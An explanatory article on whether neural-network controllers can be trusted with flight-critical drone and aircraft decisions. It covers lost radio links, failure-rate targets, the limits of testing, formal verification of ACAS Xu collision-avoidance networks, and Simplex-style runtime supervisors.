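# AI control of flight-critical decisions, and what an aircraft should do when its radio link drops

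## Who or what flies the aircraft, and which decisions are flight-critical

An uncrewed aircraft, or drone, has no pilot on board. Software on the aircraft does part of the flying, and a remote pilot on the ground does the rest, or supervises it, over a radio link. This raises two safety questions. The first, which also applies to airliners with a crew on board, is whether software that learned its behaviour from data should make decisions on which the aircraft or somebody's life depends. The second is what a remotely piloted aircraft should do by itself when the radio link fails.

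A single flight can involve both a flight-critical decision and a lost radio link. For example, a delivery drone is carrying a parcel over farmland at 300 feet. Its remote pilot is some miles away and cannot see it, which regulators call flight beyond visual line of sight. The radio link drops as a light aircraft, flying low and not transmitting its position, approaches on a converging course.

The case is invented, but the conditions in it are common. According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, helicopters, small planes, gliders and crop dusters often fly below 500 feet, in the same air as drones. Many of them are not required to carry ADS-B, the equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's GPS position at least once a second. Current US rules require small drones to give way to all of them. In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration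 (FAA) proposed giving drones that broadcast their position priority over crewed aircraft that broadcast nothing. The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). Even if the drone had priority, a pilot could not give way to it without seeing it, and small drones may go unseen.

### The layers of control

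The lowest layer of control keeps the drone the right way up. Sensors measure how it tilts and turns, and software corrects the motor speeds many times a second. The next layer compares the drone's measured position with the planned route and passes a target, such as banking left or climbing a little, to the stabilising layer. A third layer avoids traffic, terrain and obstacles, and can replace the planned path. The industry calls traffic avoidance "detect and avoid", which ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation, defines as the ability to detect conflicting traffic or other hazards and take the appropriate action. The top layer chooses the mission, including where to go, which route to take, and whether to carry on, turn back or land.

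A function is flight-critical if its failure could cause loss of the aircraft or of life. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aircraft, describes a safety-critical function as one whose failure "when required" would be catastrophic. The words "when required" matter because functions are needed at different times. Stabilisation is required throughout the flight, so it is always critical. Path-following is critical close to the ground or near other traffic, but in empty sky an error of a few metres does no harm. Avoidance can be out of order for a hundred hours without consequence, and then the aircraft's survival can depend on it for ten seconds.

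Whether a layer is flight-critical depends partly on which mistakes the other layers can catch. Mission planning is often harmless, but the US accident investigator, the NTSB (2026), attributed the crash of an uncrewed cargo aircraft to a wrong obstacle height that someone had entered into the mission planning software. During its descent, the aircraft struck a tree with its wing and went out of control. It carried no sensor that could have detected the tree and aborted the landing, so the layers below could not correct the mistake in the plan.

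Most of the equipment GAO reviewed only detects other aircraft, and the operator has to steer clear by hand, but some drones carry software that manoeuvres without the operator. The receiver for position broadcasts may be on the drone or on the ground. If the receiver is on the ground, or if the operator does the steering, losing the link removes the avoidance layer. If the receiver and the avoidance software are both on board, that layer still works, but the light aircraft in the invented flight broadcasts no position, so the drone needs a camera, a microphone or some other sensor to detect it. One person GAO interviewed said that cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds.

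Learned software is used at this point because nobody has a good hand-written rule for recognising a distant aeroplane. Amazon states that its MK30 delivery drone uses machine learning to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft, and that its cameras help assess whether the drone should evade. According to FLYING's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval*, remote pilots oversee the company's drones while the onboard system does most of the avoiding. Amazon calls this ability a possible last line of defence and says that its staff tested it by flying aeroplanes and helicopters at the drone. These are the company's own accounts, but they establish that the question is a practical one, because learned software is in a flight-critical layer of an aircraft that makes deliveries.

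### Learned controllers and conventional autopilots

A conventional autopilot consists of formulas that engineers chose. To hold a height, for instance, the software might compute

thrust correction = *a* × (target height − measured height) − *b* × (measured climb rate)

and limit the result to what the motors can deliver. The first term pushes the drone towards the target, and the second damps the motion so that it does not overshoot. Engineers pick *a* and *b*, work out in advance how the aircraft will respond to a given error, and can name the requirement that each term serves. This is deterministic control in the sense used throughout what follows: control by explicit, engineer-written rules whose response to every input people can specify and check beforehand.

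A learned controller is software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulated experience. The network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple fixed function, and repeats this over several layers. Training typically starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs score well on the examples or in the simulator. Engineers choose the data, the network's size and the scoring method, but not the weights themselves.

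Machine-learned software can be flight-critical even if it doesn't steer the aircraft. For example, a camera system may label a speck as "aircraft", and a hand-written rule may then choose the turn. The rule can act only on aircraft that the camera system has reported, so recognising them is as critical as choosing the turn.

A neural network that no longer changes is not random, though randomness is a common objection to neural networks. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" systems, which developers train and then freeze before flight, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service, and describes the frozen kind as fixed and deterministic. Given the same input twice on the same hardware, a frozen network normally produces the same output. Chance enters during training, where two runs from different random starts produce different networks.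 A frozen network can still look erratic, because two camera frames that a person could not tell apart are different inputs and may produce different outputs. This makes it easy to mistake a frozen network for a random one, and a few pages later the roadmap itself refers to "the stochastic nature of AI".

The sound objection to using a trained neural network for flight-critical decisions is that engineers cannot specify and check it as they do other aircraft systems. They normally start from requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system and then for each item of software or hardware, and show at every step that the lower requirements cover the higher ones. The FAA explains that training breaks this chain because the network replaces the lowest requirements, and nobody can trace the simple arithmetic done by its thousands of weights to the requirements above. Suppose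 the requirement is to turn away from any aircraft on course to pass within 500 feet. A reviewer of written code can find the lines that carry this out and look for cases they miss, but a network has no such lines. Failure analysis is also harder, because engineers normally list the ways a part can go wrong, and the FAA warns that the anomalous behaviour of a learned function may not even be identifiable.

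Explicit rules do not guarantee safety either. In the cargo aircraft's case, the wrong number was visible in the mission planning software. But explicit rules do allow someone to find such a mistake by reading them.

### What the command link carries

The radio link between the remote pilot and the aircraft is called the command link, or C2 link in regulations. Its international standards are in a volume of ICAO's *Annex 10 — Aeronautical Telecommunications* (2021), which applies from 26 November 2026. The link carries the pilot's control inputs up to the aircraft and the aircraft's status down. It may also carry traffic warnings and relay the pilot's conversation with air traffic control through the aircraft's radio. When messages compete, ICAO ranks flight control and configuration first, then urgent detect-and-avoid messages, then air traffic control, then safety telemetry, with routine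 telemetry much lower.

The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, points out that this link is by definition the only connection between pilot and aircraft. It may run through many components, some in series and some in parallel, but interference or changes in how radio waves propagate can still make it fail for longer than is acceptable.

ICAO distinguishes a brief interruption from a lost link. The link is interrupted when it is unavailable, discontinuous or too slow, or when its data are unreliable. If it recovers within a set period, called the lost link decision time, the flight continues as before. If the period expires first, the aircraft enters the lost link state and returns to normal only when the remote pilot takes action, even if the signal has already come back. ICAO gives no universal figure for the period and ties it to the needs of the airspace.

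If the decision time in the encounter over the farmland is ten seconds and the closing speed is 140 knots (about 72 metres a second), the two aircraft get about 720 metres closer before the drone counts its link as lost. Any response to a lost link, usually turning back, circling, landing or ending the flight, would start too late to prevent this collision. The avoidance layer has to run on board and keep working through the interruption, without waiting for the drone to count the link as lost.

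### How severe, how often, and how carefully built

Regulators classify aircraft functions by how much harm their failure could cause. For large aircraft, the FAA uses five classes and sets an acceptable average frequency of failure per flight hour for each. Corresponding design assurance levels, from A to E, set how rigorously a manufacturer must develop software and electronics.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
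|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people; crew too overloaded to rely on | about 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries; significantly more work for the crew | about 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
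| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | no limit | E |

*Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) traces the one-in-a-billion figure to a fairly rough calculation. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide. Regulators attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, or four per 10 million hours, and set a target of fewer than one per 10 million. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill, and divided the target by 100. The resulting limit of one per billion flight hours applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours.

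The FAA's fail-safe principle also requires designers to assume that any single element will fail during any one flight, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that the failure is not catastrophic. Several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A learned controller is a single element under this rule, and so is a pair of identical networks, because the two networks would make the same mistake on the same input.

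The probabilities apply to parts such as pumps, which wear out at rates that engineers can measure and multiply. The assurance levels apply to development errors, such as mistakes in software, which have no such rate because they are present from the first day and cause a failure only when a particular input triggers them. For these errors the regulator relies on development assurance, a planned and documented process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. A bad weight in a frozen network is much more like a software mistake than a worn pump. The broken chain of requirements is therefore a serious problem, because the level A process depends on that chain more than the process for any other level does.

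The assurance level depends on the function, not the algorithm. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) worked through a design in which a neural network identifies the lamps plugged into an aircraft's electronics. The function is level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting. Confusing two colours of lamp has no effect on safety, but mistaking some other device for a lamp could start a fire, and the analysis rates that error as catastrophic.

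The FAA suggests that a lower level, D, may be enough on a small uncrewed aircraft for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control, presumably because a small aircraft with nobody aboard can do limited damage when it falls. That reasoning doesn't apply well to the avoidance layer, because its failure could endanger people in another aircraft.

### Three positions on learned functions

One view is that learned functions may do flight-critical work only under deterministic control. A neural network proposes a manoeuvre, and a supervisor built from simple, verified rules checks it in flight and overrides it if it would take the aircraft out of a set of safe states. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance, and those who design the supervisors are likely to hold this view. They do not need to know everything the network might do, provided that the supervisor catches any unsafe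 manoeuvre.

Others want to certify the learned function itself by controlling the data and the training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in this direction. As Luettig and colleagues describe it, the agency's "learning assurance" adds steps to the usual development process for managing data, training the model and verifying the result. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been drafting a companion standard, ARP6983, which starts with less critical uses. The FAA leans the same way but is moving more slowly. It expects its general safety regulations to suit networks that are frozen after training, but concedes that its detailed software guidance does not. It wants experience from low-risk applications first, and regards systems that keep learning in flight as a matter for research.

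The strictest position allows no learned functions in flight-critical roles. This has been the practice in airliners, whether or not anyone defends it as a principle. In November 2024, Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. A manufacturer that follows the existing software standards also has to exclude learned functions from these roles, because the standards require a tracing of requirements that cannot be done for a neural network.

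## What testing and proof can establish about a learned collision-avoidance system

The most direct evidence about a learned controller comes from running it and counting its failures. This works the same way for a neural network as for hand-written code, because it doesn't require tracing requirements or understanding the weights. However, supporting a claim about a flight-critical function this way is difficult because of the number of hours it would take.

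### How many failure-free hours a claim takes

A frozen network is deterministic, so a "failure rate" may seem out of place. The chance lies in when traffic, weather and sensor readings will produce a situation that exposes a fault. If such situations turn up at a steady average of λ per hour, then

probability of no failure in *T* hours = exp(−λ*T*)

If a fleet has flown *T* hours without a failure, the usual convention is to reject any failure rate λ that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The probability of no failures is exp(−λ*T*), which equals 0.05 when λ*T* = ln 20, or about 3. The operator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*T*, but the record does not support a lower figure at that confidence level.

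The target for catastrophic failures of large aircraft is one per billion flight hours, which puts *T* at 3 billion. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to log that many. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. In practice, engineers would correct the fault and restart the count at zero, because the earlier hours were flown with the old version. With written code, they can at least argue that a change affected only one module. They can't make that argument for a neural network, because retraining can change every weight.

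NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can establish reliability at this level. Their example was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or one every 10 billion hours on average. The first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

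Butler and Finelli also considered "reliability growth models" as a possible shortcut. Developers find a bug, fix it and test again, and the model extrapolates the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the final version will be. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Even this estimate assumes that the trend holds far beyond the data.

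Bev Littlewood, a software reliability specialist whom Butler and Finelli quote, had written that even if a system did reach such reliability, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time". Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the argument in Bayesian form in 1993. If an observer initially treats all values of the failure rate λ as equally likely and then sees *T* hours without failure, they should put the probability of another *t* hours without failure at *T*/(*T* + *t*). This is one half when *t* equals *T*, so a thousand hours without failure justify an even bet on the next thousand. Anyone who is confident after a test of that length that the system fails only once in a billion hours must have drawn nearly all of that confidence from another source, such as a proof.

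### What accelerated simulation adds

A computer can run through encounters much faster than aircraft can fly them, but how much this helps depends on how often the system takes an input. Butler and Finelli calculated that a flight control system that takes ten inputs a second, each needing a tenth of a second to test, would need over a million years of testing to meet their target. At the same testing speed, a system that takes one input a day would need 1.3 years, and one that takes one input a month would need 16 days. They set this result aside because a flight control system cannot run that slowly.

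Collision avoidance is closer to the slow end if each encounter with another aircraft counts as one trial. After *N* encounters without a failure, the failure probability per encounter is below 3/*N* at 95% confidence. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) mention a campaign of 1.5 million simulated encounters among earlier methods of certifying such systems. If all of those encounters ended safely, the failure rate would be below two per million encounters at the same confidence. For a drone that met another aircraft on a collision course once every 1,000 flight hours, that limit would equal two failures per billion flight hours, close to the strictest target in aviation.

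So the arithmetic is less of an obstacle here than it is for flight control. The weak point is the simulator, because the bound holds only for encounters drawn in the proportions the simulator uses, with its models of sensors, wind and pilots. If real intruders turn more sharply than simulated ones, or real sensors drop out when two aircraft converge, the figure of two in a million no longer applies.

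Testers can also simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real traffic, then correct for this by weighting each result. A type of encounter that makes up one in a million real cases but one in a hundred simulated ones gets a weight of one in 10,000. This gives a more precise estimate for the same amount of computing, if the testers have guessed correctly where the danger is. Adaptive stress testing uses an algorithm to search for likely paths to a failure, and the survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites its use on airborne collision-avoidance systems. It is good at finding failures, but it cannot show that a system has none.

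### From a decision table to neural networks

Researchers have turned to mathematical proof to show that a system has no failures. Much of their work on aircraft concerns ACAS X, a family of systems planned to succeed TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large commercial aircraft must carry. ACAS Xa gives the crews of large aircraft instructions to climb or descend, ACAS Xu serves large uncrewed aircraft, and ACAS sXu serves small ones.

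Engineers compute the advice in advance. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state, the chosen action and chance. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the steps. The state records where the other aircraft (the intruder) is, how both aircraft are moving and what the previous advisory was. The actions are the possible advisories. A set of probabilities covers how the two aircraft may move in the next second. A reward function penalises near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It also penalises unnecessary alerts and changes of mind. The score *Q* of action *a* in state *s* is

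*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ × Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *T* is now the probability of moving to state *s*′, and γ discounts later rewards. The sum runs over all next states, and the maximum over the advisories available in each. The score is the immediate reward plus the expected value of acting as well as possible from then on. A computer on the ground starts with every score at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle. In flight, the software only has to look up the scores for its present state and choose the advisory with the best one.

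Anyone can read the entries of this table, though nobody writes them by hand, and each covers a known range of encounters. The table needs a lot of memory because every extra variable multiplies the number of states. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020) describes an sXu prototype whose table has 20 distances, 41 bearings, 41 headings, 6 speeds for the drone, 12 for the intruder, 10 values for the time until the two reach the same height, and 5 previous advisories. The table therefore has 121 million states, each with five scores, and takes about 2 GB. For Xu, *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) reports that the first tables would have needed hundreds of gigabytes and that engineers thinned them to 2 GB. Even that may be too much for certified avionics, which have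 little memory.

Neural networks can approximate the table in far less space. For ACAS Xu, developers trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers as input and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees a second. Katz and colleagues put the total size at under 3 MB, a reduction of nearly a thousandfold. The reduction was larger for the sXu prototype, from about 2 GB to 792 kB in 50 networks.

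The sXu networks choose the table's advisory in 94.4% of states. Some of the differences in the remaining states matter little, because two advisories can score almost the same, but we can't tell from an average which ones do matter. According to *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables*, such approximations cannot be certified for aircraft unless they can be verified exhaustively.

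This system is easier to verify than most learned controllers because it has only a few inputs, its networks are small, and the table gives the intended answer for every stored state. A camera network for recognising distant aeroplanes, by contrast, takes in many thousands of pixels, and there is no table to check it against.

### Proofs about a single output

Katz and colleagues produced the first substantial proofs, using a method called Reluplex. Each neuron in the ACAS Xu networks passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. If we knew which neurons were "on" (passing on their sums) and which were "off" (outputting zero), the network would reduce to linear equations, which a standard solver handles easily. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, far too many to try. Reluplex starts with values that may break the on-off rule for some neurons and repairs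 them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when the repairs to a neuron keep failing. Often it needed to split only about a tenth of the neurons.

To prove a property, the tool searches for an input that violates it. If it exhausts every possibility without finding one, the property holds for all inputs in the stated range. This is much stronger than passing every test because it covers even the inputs between the points a tester might sample.

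Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower (in these networks, the lowest score marks the best advisory). Using Reluplex, they proved this property for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours of computing, but ran out of time on the other four. Two other properties, which forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, held for all 42 networks tested.

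Another property requires that "clear of conflict" never rank as the worst option under conditions similar to those of the first property, but in 35 networks it could. Katz and colleagues explain that this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The tool had found a real violation, but people had to judge whether the network or the property was wrong. A different counterexample did expose a fault, an input on which a network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already hinted at the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

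For speed, Katz and colleagues' tool used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. They tracked the rounding error and corrected it when it grew, but conceded that this does not guarantee that a "proved" result is right.

### Why single-output properties do not imply collision avoidance

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output for a single input, but an encounter lasts a minute or more and the system issues a new advisory every second. For example, one property forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. A network that alternated between strong left and strong right turns every second would satisfy this property, but the drone would keep flying roughly straight and hit the intruder.

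Conversely, a network that sometimes gives unstable advice can still be safe over a whole encounter, because the advice does no harm if the aircraft can recover from it in the following seconds. Irfan and colleagues checked whether small changes in input could alter the sXu networks' advice. The advice was stable in 99.66% of the sampled volume for the median network, but in only 67% for the worst. The same networks passed an analysis of whole encounters, within limits described below.

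Single-output properties can together establish safety if they account for how aircraft move. For each advisory, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) defined the region of states in which giving it is safe. By induction, an aircraft never reaches a collision if it starts in a state from which escape is possible and every permitted advisory leads to another such state. A tool like Reluplex can then search for any input on which the network gives an advisory outside its region.

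A similar check gave a poor result for a network that had learned by trial and error, without a table to imitate. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, the aircraft must climb or descend to avoid an intruder that is trying to hit it. The researchers divided the possible states into 23.2 million small cubes and found 185,000 critical ones, where the right action still guarantees escape but a wrong one may not. They proved the network's choice safe in only 21,400 of these, or 12%, and found a counterexample in over 90% of the rest. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters ever entered a critical cube, so the controller would have looked much better to a tester watching ordinary runs. An intruder trying to collide is a harsh standard, but the network's size doesn't explain the failed proofs, since it has just two layers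 of 16 neurons.

### Proofs about whole encounters

Julian and Kochenderfer verified complete encounters by following every course that an encounter could take. They used two open-source systems of their own, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu and Xa. They divided the space of encounters into cells and used a verification tool to list every advisory that the network could give anywhere in each cell. Then, starting from all the cells in which an encounter could begin, they computed every cell the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated the step. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no near collision, then no near collision can happen under the assumptions of the analysis.

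The method is conservative because it includes some courses that no real aircraft could follow. A proof of safety therefore holds if its assumptions do, but a collision that the method finds reachable may appear only because the cells are too coarse. Irfan and colleagues applied the same method to the sXu networks and got no answer with 6.9 million cells, but a proof of safety with 34.6 million.

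The proofs hold only if the aircraft follow the model closely enough. VerticalCAS stayed safe when the drone's acceleration differed from the assumed value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but the proof failed at 6. HorizontalCAS tolerated almost no error in turn rate. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained a new version that alerts earlier and more often, and it tolerated errors of 0.2 degrees a second. Checking the 40 HorizontalCAS networks took 227 processor-hours. Rerunning such a proof after retraining takes days or less, whereas a count of flight hours would have to restart from zero.

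Delay and sensor error could make the proofs fail. When VerticalCAS advice took three seconds to have effect, near collisions became reachable, because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an older instruction. Adding a hand-written rule outside the network to block a second reversal restored the proof. With a 5% error in the measured position, the computing time for HorizontalCAS rose a hundredfold and the proof failed, again because of repeated reversals. The HorizontalCAS proof also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed.

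Irfan and colleagues applied the same analysis to the original sXu table. With exact turns, the method guaranteed at least 1,000 feet of separation for the networks and 781 feet for the table. With a turn error of 0.1 degrees a second, only the networks' guaranteed separation stayed above the 500-foot limit. These figures are guaranteed minimums, not measured distances, so they don't prove that the table is worse, but they do show that being readable by people doesn't make a table safe.

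In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) check whether a neural network ever advises a manoeuvre outside a set that earlier researchers had proved safe for unlimited time. This avoids having to follow the aircraft's motion second by second. The check took between 47 and 300 seconds for networks that advise climbs and descents. In one case, the network advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet a minute, then reversed to a descent at the same rate when descending was unsafe.

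### The ACAS Xu prototype in closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, ran a test of this kind on the networks that Katz and colleagues had studied. They divided all possible near collisions into 1.27 million groups and worked backwards from each, second by second, to find the earlier states that could have led to it. If those states include two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, the system has let an ordinary encounter end in a near collision. They kept the number of cases finite by analysing a version of the system that rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before the network runs, and then replayed each suspicious encounter on the original system.

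The assumptions favoured the networks. The intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the drone obeyed every advisory at once. Even so, the search usually found a near collision in under a minute, and replays confirmed the near collisions. In one encounter, the drone was too slow to get clear after the turn command. In another, it was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In a third, the intruder flew at only 390 feet per second (231 knots). A few seconds before the near collision, the advice switched from weak left to strong right just as the intruder's bearing jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Those bearings are the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input scale, and Bak and Tran suspect that the jump caused the failure.

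They then looked for conditions under which they could prove safety, and proved that the rounded system was safe when the drone flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (590 to 710 knots). Those speeds are faster than airliners cruise, and the proof does not apply to the original, unrounded networks. At speeds just below this range, the search again found a near collision in the original system.

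| Analysis | Networks | Speeds of own aircraft and intruder (ft/s) | Result | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS | 200 and 185 | Safe, with at least 1,046 ft separation | 227 processor-hours |
| Irfan and colleagues | sXu prototype | 186 and 142 | Safe, with at least 1,000 ft separation | about 4 hours per network |
| Bak and Tran | Xu prototype | 100–1,200 and 0–1,200 | Near collisions | usually under a minute |
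| Bak and Tran | Xu prototype with rounding | 1,000–1,200 and 0–1,200 | Safe | 32 minutes |

The intruder flies straight in every row of the table. The first two proofs each cover only one pair of speeds, and the prototype was also safe at some speeds. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at the values Julian and Kochenderfer used, the rounded system passed verification in about a minute.

Bak and Tran also tested ordinary simulation by running batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch averaged 17 near collisions. When the aircraft started at different heights and converged, the average was 0.07, so a single batch had about a 93% chance of showing no failures. A claim of fewer than two failures per million such encounters would have been true, but the system would still have had faults that a directed search found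 within a minute.

This result shows that networks can satisfy most of a list of sensible single-output properties and still steer an aircraft into a near collision. It is evidence against an early prototype, not against neural networks in general. The search covered only the networks and not the table they compress, so it cannot show how much of the fault came from compression.

It also did not settle what a full proof would take. A year later, Sheikhi and Bak still considered it infeasible to verify the original networks over their whole range of speeds and positions. They proposed a graded series of easier problems and ran random encounters to see how hard each one was. On the full problem, in which positions, headings and speeds all vary, near collisions were roughly 50 to 75 times as frequent when the intruder held a steady turn as when it flew straight. On some of the easier problems,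 a turn made much less difference, and in a few cases it made near collisions rarer. None of the proofs in the table covers a turning intruder.

### Keeping part of the table

If nobody can prove a network adequate everywhere, engineers can restrict its use to the situations where they have proved it adequate. Damour and colleagues (2021) built a hybrid system this way in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They treat the standardised table as the requirement. They consider the ten Reluplex properties insufficient for certification, partly because nothing explicitly links those properties to the collision-avoidance standard.

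The team divided the space of encounters into boxes along the table's grid lines. A network passes a box if every advisory it can give inside the box is one that the table also gives there. For the boxes that fail, the team kept the original table's entries as a "safety net". In flight, a checking module finds the box that the aircraft is in and uses the network if that box passed, or the safety net if it failed. This resembles run-time assurance, except that engineers know before take-off exactly where the safety net will replace the network.

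Developers normally hold back some data to check whether a network has merely memorised its examples. In this design, the team wanted the network to memorise the table, so they trained and tested it on the whole table. It was still less accurate at short range, where accuracy matters most.

The full five-input problem has nearly 37 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues reduced it to 304,000 by fixing the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and putting both aircraft at the same height. They argue that slower aircraft mostly get similar advice. A fast approximate checker handled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and exact tools took another 48 to 63 hours to check the rest, depending on the network. The hard boxes were those where the system has to order a turn.

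The hybrid guarantees that, within the conditions checked, the aircraft does what the table would have done. This is a clear answer to a narrower question than Bak and Tran's. If the table would let two aircraft collide, so will the hybrid. The method also needs an existing table, which rules it out for functions such as recognising aircraft in camera images.

### Results from 2025 and 2026, and what aircraft carry

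*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) applies the hybrid to the open-source HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, and links the proofs to the objectives of a forthcoming industry standard for learned functions. In the earlier hybrid, the network took up most of the memory, so keeping part of the table as a correct fallback added little.

Verification tools have changed more than the properties they are used to check. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) both include ACAS Xu, with the same ten properties used in 2017. Four of these apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. A tool could solve all of them without showing that any encounter ends safely.

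*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is relevant to the rounding problem that Katz and colleagues left open. Some verification tools now produce a proof along with their answer, so that a separate, simpler program can check the proof. A certification authority would then have to trust only that program. The paper tests ways of shortening such proofs, on the ACAS Xu networks among others.

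*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates the second property, instead of checking whether any violation exists. Like simulation results, these limits depend on an assumed distribution of inputs, but they account for every input in the range, not just a sample. The paper describes the property as forbidding "clear of conflict" as the best advisory, whereas Katz and colleagues forbade it as the worst. The newer wording would forbid the sensible advisory when the intruder is distant and slower. This may be a mistake only in the description, but if the wrong property were verified, the proof would look just as rigorous.

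So far as public documents show, none of these results has led to a network controlling collision avoidance on an aircraft in service, and the networks that researchers have analysed for almost a decade remain prototypes. The official sXu logic is a table, which the standards bodies ASTM and RTCA distribute. Irfan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that engineers had flight-tested the table version and planned to flight-test a network version. The standard for ACAS Xu also uses tables, and Pagetti (2023) still described replacing them with networks as research, with the table as backup.

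## How a deterministic supervisor limits a learned controller

Large neural networks are hard to verify, so run-time assurance leaves the learned controller unverified. Engineers verify only the supervisor, which follows simple written rules and can override the controller.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a more complex controller doesn't make the supervisor harder to verify, and that developers don't have to verify the supervisor again when they change the controller. They add that developers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

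### The Simplex architecture

The idea comes from factories. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described plants that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take the majority output. This doesn't help against design errors, because every copy has the same ones. It also makes upgrades awkward. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones. If they upgrade the majority, any bug in the new version can reach the output.

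Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, pairs the new software with a trusted program that meets the same safety requirements in a different way and need not produce the same output. They compare the trusted program to an oxygen mask, which is a poor replacement for a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive. Crenshaw (2008), a student of Lui Sha's, later described Simplex as a general way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

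Sha explained the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that cannot be verified and a slow one that is proven correct. A small verified layer lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any. The layer then checks the order in a single pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program contains.

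A steering command, unlike a sorted list, often can't be checked for correctness. Sha's solution is for the supervisor to check the state the command would lead to. The supervisor allows the command, even a poor one, if the simple controller could still stabilise the aircraft from that state, and otherwise rejects it.

Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. When the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. The 777 is a precedent for using this arrangement in airliners, but it is not evidence about neural networks, because engineers wrote both controllers.

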